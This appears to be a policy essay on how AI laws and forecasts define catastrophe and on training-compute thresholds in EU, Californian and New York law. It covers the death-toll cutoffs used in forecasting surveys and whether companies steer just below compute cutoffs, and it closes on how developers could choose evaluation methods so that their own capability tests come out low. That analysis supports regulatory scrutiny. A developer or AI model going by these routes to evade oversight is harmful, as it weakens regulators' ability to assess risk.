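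Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely at both cutoffs, according to summaries of the results by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Both groups answered the same questions, so different definitions cannot explain the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

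The five-year window has the same weakness as the single-incident condition, on a far larger scale. A disaster that killed 1.9% of people every year for twenty years would kill nearly a third of them, yet fewer than 10% would die in any five-year period.

A definition based on deaths can also leave out outcomes that other forecasters count. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, far above the tournament's figures for extinction. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Ord's estimate runs to 2120 and covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen while billions of people were still alive.

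### The same beliefs with different headlines

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the death toll used to define one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an AI disaster killing more than x people is proportional to x^(−0.5). Moving the cutoff from a to b then multiplies the probability by (a/b)^0.5. Raising the cutoff from 50 deaths to 100 reduces the probability by about 29%, and raising it from 1% of humanity to 10% reduces it by about 68%.

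Suppose two forecasters accept this curve and both think there is a 20% chance of a disaster with more than 50 deaths over some period.

| Deaths needed for a "catastrophe" | Probability on the shared curve |
|---|---|
| More than 50 | 20% |
| More than 100 | 14% |
| More than 1% of humanity | 0.016% |
| More than 10% of humanity | 0.005% |

Two forecasters can have the same beliefs about how likely every possible death toll is and still seem to disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. If one uses a cutoff like California's and the other uses the tournament's, the first could report a 20% chance and the second 1 in 20,000.

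Real forecasts show a similar effect. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. When the same panel was asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by then, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. A journalist could truthfully report either that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not or that a global one is unlikely.

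If these answers were points on a single curve, the probability would fall roughly as x^(−0.15) to x^(−0.25), where x is the cutoff in deaths. Moving the cutoff from 50 deaths to 100 would lower the probability by only 10% to 16%. The calculation is rough because the first question also counted financial damage and the second specified the pace of AI progress, but it suggests that the choice between 50 and 100 deaths matters much less than the choice between dozens and hundreds of millions.

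Two definitions with the same death cutoff can also cover different events. The panel most often expected AI-driven harm to come from cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. If an AI system running a power grid made an error that killed 200 people, the event would meet the survey's cutoff. It probably would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because the model had not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control.

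Dollar cutoffs make the definitions even harder to compare. California's cutoffs treat $1 billion as equivalent to 50 victims, or $20 million each. The 2026 survey paired 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) paired a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 each, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Meeting either figure is enough, so a "catastrophe" in their study could easily be purely financial. They acknowledge that their cutoffs for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind was easiest to quantify.

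### The case for a floor

A high minimum keeps a law about extreme harm from being applied to other things people dislike about AI. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with concerns such as misinformation and privacy. *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines Newsom wanting to shut down the chatbot Grok over political posts. His attorney general replies that the bill covers only catastrophic harm, and the post concludes that a court would be unlikely to interpret the $500 million damage threshold as covering the posts.

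This is a good argument for having a floor and for stating it as a number. "Mass casualties" and "comparable severity" gave officials more room for interpretation than the post suggests, whereas nobody can count an offensive post as 51 serious injuries. But the argument does not favour 50 over 30 or 200, since any of these would keep the law from being applied to political speech.

Harms below a law's floor can still be regulated. Companies covered by SB 53 or the RAISE Act must still obey every other law that applies to them, and both acts require them to report some incidents with only one victim. A floor is harder to defend in forecasting, where there is no official overreach to guard against and readers may want to know about disasters of every size.

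### Probability at every severity

Safety engineers can describe risk across a range of harms instead of using a single cutoff. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a 1981 definition by Kaplan and Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An analyst can add up the scenarios to draw a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of harm. California's 50 deaths and the tournament's 10% of humanity are two points on that curve.

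Insurers build such curves from two parts: how often harmful events occur and how large the losses are. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies this approach to AI. In one simple version, events occur at random at some average rate, and losses follow an exponential distribution. If the average event kills 50 people, then only about one in 180 million of the events that kill more than 50 kills more than 1,000. On the x^(−0.5) curve, the share is 22%. Two forecasters could therefore give the same probability at California's cutoff but very different probabilities for larger disasters, and reporting only the first number would hide their disagreement.

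A scale with several levels is easier to use than a single cutoff. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of harm by deaths, dollars, lost jobs and other effects. Each boundary is still a cutoff, but an event just above one moves up a single level instead of going from nothing to "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to divide their probabilities among five levels of harm. On that scale, an attack that kills 51 people is "substantial", below "severe" and "catastrophic".

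Researchers can reintroduce a cutoff when they summarize such results. Saeri and colleagues report that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They warn that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes in the severity scale could move individual risks across it. Their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. A risk estimated at 11% with a similarly wide interval could easily belong below the 10% cutoff.

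A regulator who used a full curve would still have to decide how much probability to accept at each severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that this choice may reflect a particular ethical view. The extreme end of the curve would also rest on judgement, because nobody has data on AI disasters that kill millions. Forecasters can get much of the benefit from a few points on the curve. The 2026 survey already gives one point at 50 deaths and another at a tenth of humanity, and a question about a million deaths would help fill the gap between them.

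## What do the compute thresholds in AI laws switch on?

California's and New York's laws on catastrophic risk cover only developers of very large models. Both laws, like the EU's AI Act, measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. Each of the three laws sets a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

### Why legislators chose compute

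Regulators cannot test a model before it exists, but developers know in advance roughly how many operations a large training run will take, because they have to reserve chips for it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main run starts whether it will pass a threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a different paper called *Training Compute Thresholds*, list other advantages of using compute: it is easy to calculate, cloud companies can check it without learning how the model works, and it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

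Compute also predicts ability, though loosely. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's errors in predicting unseen text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that practical skills follow compute less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

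Other skills have appeared at other levels of compute, and some researchers attribute the jumps to tests that mark each answer as either right or wrong. None of this is a reason to expect a jump in risk at exactly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think the EU's legislators probably chose 10^25 to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time.

### Duties on each side of the line

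| Cutoff | Status in late 2026 | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | In use, but not binding | No duties for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | In force | The duties in the row above, with exemptions for open-source models | Those duties without the exemptions, plus notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
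| California's SB 53: 10^26 operations | In force | None | A short public report on each new model, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| SB 53: 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force | The duties in the row above | Those duties, plus a published safety plan, risk summaries and fines of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act: the same two numbers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
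| US Executive Order 14110: 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | None | Reports to the government on training plans, the security of model weights and safety tests |

The largest cliff is at the EU's upper compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer just below it mainly has to produce documents, while one just above it must also test the model by attacking it, reduce any risks it might pose across the EU, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers on either side of the threshold since August 2, 2026.

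The jump is largest for developers of open-source models. Below 10^25 FLOP, a developer that releases its model under a free licence and publishes the weights needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Above that threshold, it has the same duties as a company that sells access to a model and keeps the weights private.

The lower EU threshold matters less, and the Commission treats it as a rule of thumb. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 is. The Commission wanted a figure typical of models with about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It first proposed 10^22, then raised this tenfold after deciding that some of its examples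 were research models that the law was not meant to cover, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The eight examples it kept range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so it could have defended several other numbers.

In California, the duties a developer takes on at 10^26 depend on its revenue. A company that crosses that threshold with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines don't apply to it. The heavier duties begin when the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer could therefore have to adopt a safety plan in January because its revenue grew, even though its model had not changed.

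Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Legislators use it to judge which companies can afford to comply, but it is imperfect for that too, since a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Few companies with little revenue are likely to train a model with 10^26 operations, however, because the run would cost roughly $140 million. That estimate assumes about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour.

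### Exceptions to the EU's line

The EU's 10^25 FLOP figure creates only a presumption. A developer that notifies the Commission can argue, using actual or forecast test results, that its model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The developer bears the burden of proof and must comply while it waits. It cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe. A developer with an unremarkable model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore still faces a cliff, but may later be released from the extra duties.

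The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model that took only 10^24 FLOP to train. The American executive order set a second, much lower cutoff for such models, which ESM3 would probably have exceeded.

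The number may matter more in practice than these exceptions suggest. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that it will, because the act is unclear about what counts as a general-purpose model, whereas 10^25 is a definite cutoff.

### Sixteen or seventeen trillion tokens

For many language models, training compute is about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

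Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Few users would notice any difference between the two models, since the second is trained on only about 6% more text.

The Commission also lets developers estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. On 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, the smaller run takes 28 days and the larger one about 42 hours more. If the smaller model's developer estimated that share at 42% instead of 40%, the change would be enough to put the model above 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training usually achieves between 20%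 and 60%.

### What counts as training?

The gap between the two models is smaller than many of the uncertainties in the count. The table below applies several choices, one at a time, to the model trained on 16 trillion tokens.

| How the developer counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Main training run only | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Adding private synthetic data | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Adding later training that makes up 20% of the total | 1.2 × 10^25 |
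| Actual figure if the estimate is 30% too low | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Hardware method, if it gives a figure 1.4 times as high | 1.34 × 10^25 |

Synthetic data is training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The Commission counts the compute used for discarded text too, so if a 100-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, the full 10^24 FLOP is added to the training total. But developers need not count the compute used to make synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues preferred to leave out reusable synthetic data altogether, though they acknowledged that the act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

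Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from how well they score, has made training compute even harder to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually added about 1% and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later training. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, but it excludes compute used to train a separate model that scores the answers or a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate.

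The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, a margin almost five times the gap between the two example models. Yet developers must report the figure to two significant digits, which suggests more precision than the rules require. The choice of method can matter as much as the margin. When Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended requiring both and taking the geometric mean, but the Commission lets developers choose either method. Regulators also have few ways to check the result. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and US rules have relied on developers' own figures.

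Who does the training can also matter. In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the developer of the 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP model uses another 10^24 FLOP to improve it. The total passes 10^25, and the extra duties apply. If a different company does the same work, it has used only about a tenth of the original compute, so under the guidelines probably neither company would have the extra duties.

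The one-third rule also creates a cliff. If the original model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it with 0.9 × 10^25 has none of these duties, while one that uses 1.1 × 10^25 has all the duties for models with systemic risk. SB 53 avoids this jump by adding the compute a developer uses for modifications to the compute used for the original model, whoever trained it. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

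Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. The available counts broadly support them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two were above 10^26. If the other 28 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about three were less than 30% above the EU's 10^25 threshold. A similar number may have been just below it. The counting method could determine which duties the developers of those few models had.

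### How a fixed line drifts

Even if compute is measured perfectly, a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. According to research cited in the Institute for Law & AI's article, this improvement is equivalent to doubling the amount of compute every nine months. If that trend has continued since EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, matching the ability of a model that took 10^25 FLOP then would now take about 6 × 10^23, a sixteenth as much.

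The largest training runs have also grown, and at fourfold a year their compute would have increased 64-fold over the same three years. To keep covering models as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model was in late 2023, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. To keep covering only models as close to the frontier as a 10^25 FLOP model was then, it would have to raise the threshold to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. One threshold could serve both aims in 2023, but they would now require thresholds about a thousandfold apart.

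The act's wording favours raising the threshold, because it ties systemic risk to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission says this level will change as models improve. Yet a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 does not become harmless because newer models are better at it. Society may adapt, for example by using AI to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would exploit, but trends in training compute don't show how quickly this happens.

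Regulators' capacity is a more practical reason to raise the threshold. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement was due to begin. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. That would be more than four models per current staff member, though some of these models may not fall under the act.

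Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April 2025, the higher threshold would have cut the number of models above it from about 30 to two. By the end of 2028, on the median forecasts, it would only cut the number from 165 to 81. They also suggested tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but developers planning a model would find it harder to know which duties would apply.

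The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law, but it has not yet done so. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the changes that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes do not include a new compute figure, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, still listed 10^25 as the threshold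 in force in September.

California's procedure is slower. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer each year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Critics and defenders

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that compute is a poor predictor of a model's abilities and an even poorer predictor of its risks. Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on her essay, contrasts compute with birth weight, which doctors use as a cutoff because it has a well-established relationship with harm to infants. Better data and training methods can make a model more capable without more compute. The primer gives the example of Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The danger also depends on how people use the model.

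That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the smaller model trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, the smaller model still used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. It was also newer, so the example mostly shows the drift caused by better methods. Among models of about the same age, compute is a better guide. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly go with smaller prediction errors. They agree with Hooker, however, that compute does not reliably predict performance on a particular task, which matters to a regulator worried about a specific danger such as biological weapons.

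The policy writer Dean Ball raises a different objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, where he compares compute thresholds with the rules that treat American banks differently according to their size. Banks generally want to grow, which works against any temptation to stay small to get lighter rules. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so AI companies already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Whether they act on that reason is an empirical question.

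Ball also thinks legislators have no good way to handle drift. If they keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies build equally capable models soon afterwards without oversight. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He would rather rely on existing law, technical standards and better safety testing, but accepts that reporting requirements for the largest training runs could remain.

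A compute threshold that rises over time misses smaller companies that later reach the same abilities as the largest developers. The Institute for Law & AI's article suggests that such a threshold can still be useful, because the largest developers usually reach a new ability first, and watching them gives everyone else time to prepare defences before smaller companies catch up. This argument works only if regulators and developers use that time, and it is weaker when the smaller companies are only months behind.

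Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. Like Arnold and Bernardo, they defend using it as an initial filter, adding that the filter has to work before the model is finished, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. They would also allow precautionary safeguards to depend on compute, provided that developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

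This defence fits some laws better than others. The executive order mostly required reports. In California, a company with less than $500 million in revenue also faces fairly light duties when it passes 10^26. The EU's threshold triggers a closer look through evaluations, but it also triggers security and risk-reduction duties before anyone has seen the results. A developer can ask the Commission to remove the extra duties but must meet them in the meantime. Heim and Koessler consider the EU act largely consistent with their proposal.

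A filter also has to catch dangerous models, and the critics' case on this point has become stronger because many models now improve their answers by using more compute after training, for instance by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times. Ansari suggests that such a model might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to gain an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP in a model that answers at once. None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer its users. The European Commission could designate such a model as a systemic risk after seeing what it can do, but California's SB 53 would not cover it unless the legislature changed the definition.

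## Do companies steer around the cutoffs?

Dean Ball's objection to compute thresholds implies that some developers will train slightly smaller models to avoid extra duties. Economists have tested similar predictions about taxes and found that firms do stay below cutoffs that would raise their costs. The chipmaker Nvidia has openly designed products to fit just inside US export limits. AI developers have a motive and several ways to do the same with their models, but there is almost no public evidence on whether they do.

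### How economists detect bunching

Bunching is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff. To measure it, economists estimate how many cases would have been there without the cutoff. They count the cases in narrow bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the cutoff, and extend the curve through the bands near it. Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in the band just below a tax cutoff and 95 in the band just above, but the tax office finds 130 and 65. About 30 firms have probably kept themselves below the cutoff. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) links the method's recent popularity to the growing availability of administrative data.

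The method measures effects only near the cutoff. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) shows that it can miss most of a notch's effect. Until 2009, Finnish firms whose equipment and other capital lost more than €50,500 in value a year paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms just below that line. Parliament abolished the notch from 2010, so the economists could use records of every Finnish firm to compare the economy with and without it.

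The economists compared the yearly growth of firms just below the cutoff with that of smaller firms, and estimated that 18% of the firms that would have crossed the cutoff in a given year held back. A firm that holds back starts the next year smaller than it would have been, so the shortage of firms above the cutoff gradually spreads to larger sizes. While the notch existed, there were about 18% fewer firms above the cutoff than there would otherwise have been, and the gap extended to firms more than eight times the cutoff's size. The economists also used data from 2005–2007 alone to predict firm sizes without the notch, and their predictions closely matched the actual sizes in 2011–2013.

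The notch also made the affected firms about 10% smaller in employment, capital and value added. A conventional comparison of firms above and below the line, before and after the repeal, shows almost no effect. The firms that had held back their growth were in the lower group before the repeal and joined the upper group afterwards. They were smaller than the firms already there, so they lowered that group's average, which hid the growth. Jysmä and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how many firms had moved. They had to assume that those firms had resembled the ones that stayed below, which nobody can fully test.

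The economists concluded that most of the response was real, meaning that firms stayed smaller rather than only looking smaller to the tax office. Audited accounts showed the same pattern as tax returns. The economists found no sign that owners had split their firms to escape the tax, and little sign that firms had switched to rented equipment or outsourcing.

### Chips designed to fit export limits

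In October 2022, the US government began to require licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing performance but slower links to other chips. According to techyes (2022), an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it. Nvidia then released the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

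The table lists each rule and Nvidia's response. The figures for the 2023 limits come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The H20 figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), and the figures for the 2026 limits come from Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. A chip's processing score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation's inputs. Density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

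| US rule | Which data-centre chips it covered | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second | A800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Score of at least 4,800; or 2,400 with density of at least 1.6; or 1,600 with density of at least 3.2 | H20, with a score of 2,368 and density of 2.9 |
| Spring 2025 | The H20 itself now needed a licence | Work on two new chips for China |
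| January 2026 | Licences possible for chips that score below 21,000, read memory at under 6,500 gigabytes a second and are readily available in the US | Sales of the ordinary H200, with a score of about 15,800 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, changed the limits in 2023 because it thought chips like the A800 could be nearly as good for training AI models as the banned ones. Nvidia announced the H20 the next month. If the H20 had been 1.4% faster, it would have needed a licence. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip also exceeded the 4,800 limit, by 10%, so the company produced the 4090D, which scores 4,707, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*.

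The 2023 rule also changed which features Nvidia cut. Because the agency had dropped the limit on link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice as fast as the A800's. The rule did not limit how fast a chip could read its memory, which usually determines how quickly the chip can run a finished model. The H20 is much slower than the banned H100 at training but 20% faster at running models, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank IFP. IFP argues that running models has become part of building them, because developers run models to generate synthetic data and to do reinforcement learning.

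A chipmaker can profit from developing high-performance chips for China if it sells enough of them before the rules change. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the 2023 rule as a warning to chipmakers not to bother: "The rules will catch up." But the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months, and by spring 2025 Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. The US government then required a licence for the H20, which cost Nvidia an estimated $5.5 billion in revenue, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. That August, it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the proceeds, which gave Nvidia a reason to negotiate as well as to redesign its chips.

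The January 2026 rule did more to remove the incentive. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* explains that the government will license a chip only if it is readily available in the US, and that it caps shipments to China relative to US volumes. A chip that Nvidia makes only for China therefore doesn't qualify. But the government also allowed much better chips into China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

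### Too few models for a bunching test

Nvidia's chip specifications, the dates and the company's own statement show that it steered around the cutoffs, so no statistical test is needed. There is no comparable record for AI models. No developer appears to have said publicly that it kept a model below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid legal duties, but one that had done so would have little reason to say it.

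Companies plausibly have a motive to stay below the cutoffs. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a company crossing the European or American threshold was "going to spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". Cohere also warned that thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of addressing risks, but this was a prediction.

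There are too few models to test whether they bunch just below the cutoff. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. A few months later there were about 30, of which perhaps three were less than 30% above the cutoff. Suppose that without steering there would be three models in that band and three in a matching band just below the cutoff. If one developer trims its model to get under the cutoff, the split becomes four to two, but chance alone would put at least four of six models below the cutoff about a third of the time. Researchers would need about 70 models in the two bands to have an 80% chance of detecting steering at this rate.

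The available compute figures are also too imprecise for a bunching test. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and the two standard ways of estimating it differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Errors of that size could spread a real cluster of models across both sides of the cutoff. The European Commission has better information about models above 10^25 FLOP, because developers must notify it of them, but the test also needs data on models just below that level.

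A strong model trained with modest compute is weak evidence by itself that its developer steered around a cutoff. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. But DeepSeek had reason to use less compute regardless of the EU's threshold. Its chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

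### Moving compute from training to inference

Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute for inference (running the finished model to answer a request). On one mathematics benchmark that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, letting a model make ten times as many attempts at each problem helped as much as training it with five times the compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. Their estimate is consistent with Ansari's example of a model trained on 10^24 FLOP that matches one trained on 10^26. They recommend that regulators convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount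 of training compute and add it to the total.

They acknowledge that avoiding a threshold this way could be uneconomic, because every answer takes more compute. In a rough calculation, the smaller model normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per token and the larger one 10^12, but the smaller one would need 10^13 to 10^14 to match the larger. Its developer would save about 10^26 FLOP in training but use up that saving after producing 1 trillion to 11 trillion tokens. A service that gives 100 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would use it up in ten days to four months. A company that needs only a few thousand excellent answers for its own research never would. The loophole is therefore more attractive for models that a few people use intensively than for mass-market products.

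Developers have moved towards using more compute for inference, as with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but this does not by itself show that they are steering around the cutoffs, because longer reasoning improves answers whether or not a model is near a threshold. A larger shift among developers close to a threshold than among those far from it would be better evidence. Jysmä and colleagues made a similar comparison between the growth of firms near the tax cutoff and that of smaller firms.

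Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, may be a cheaper way around a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can reduce the compute needed to about a tenth, and the EU does not count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total. A developer could train a large model, keep it in-house and sell only the smaller one. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the success of this approach would depend heavily on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

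### Does staying below the line reduce risk?

If a developer responds to a threshold by training a less capable model, the risk probably falls, but users lose whatever benefits the stronger model would have brought. If the developer reaches the same ability through distillation or extra inference, the risk stays about the same and the regulator learns less about the model. Misreporting also leaves the risk unchanged and makes the official figures less trustworthy.

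Real cases can be mixed, as with the H20, which gave Chinese companies a much weaker chip for training but a better one for running models. It can also be hard to tell misreporting from a favourable choice of method. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the Chinese memory maker Changxin "recalculated" its chip features to fall below the 2022 limits. An AI developer in the EU may choose between two methods of counting training compute, so it could legally use whichever gives the lower figure.

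Regulators could learn more by comparing models just below a threshold with models just above it. If the models below were clearly weaker, steering under the threshold probably reduced risk. If they were equally capable, developers might have found a way around the compute measure, or compute might be a poor guide to capability over such a small range. Capability tests cannot reveal false reports of compute, so regulators would need training logs or cloud companies' records to detect them. The Commission can designate highly capable models below 10^25 FLOP, which gives developers less reason to stay under the line while keeping the same capability.

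### Choosing how to test

Some companies have said they will add safeguards or take other steps when their AI reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. They typically run many of the tests themselves, which can give them more influence over the result than they have when counting compute. For example, they choose the tasks, and a test of textbook biology questions may give a very different result from a test of practical laboratory problems.

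A company also decides how hard to try to draw out a model's ability. It can supply better instructions and tools, train the model further on similar tasks or allow more attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will solve about 5% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and about 51% with 14. If the cutoff is 50%, the company has to act in the second case but not in the first. Either choice is defensible, since one attempt resembles casual use and many attempts resemble what a determined attacker would do.

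Companies can also influence a result by choosing when to stop testing. Staff who look for mistakes after an unwelcome score but accept a welcome one at once will tend to get the result they wanted, even if they are honest. Repeated testing also raises the odds of getting that result by chance. A company can limit its own discretion by fixing the tasks, the effort and the stopping rule before it sees any scores, or by letting outsiders set them. Otherwise, readers of a published score may be unable to tell whether the company steered it.

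### When steering is worth the cost

The further a planned model is above a cutoff, the more its developer must give up to get below it. A developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the EU's threshold by using 2% less training text. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to give up 90% of its compute, and probably its place among the leading companies. Shaviro's taxpayer was in a similar position, because earning less could leave her better off only if her income was just over the cutoff.

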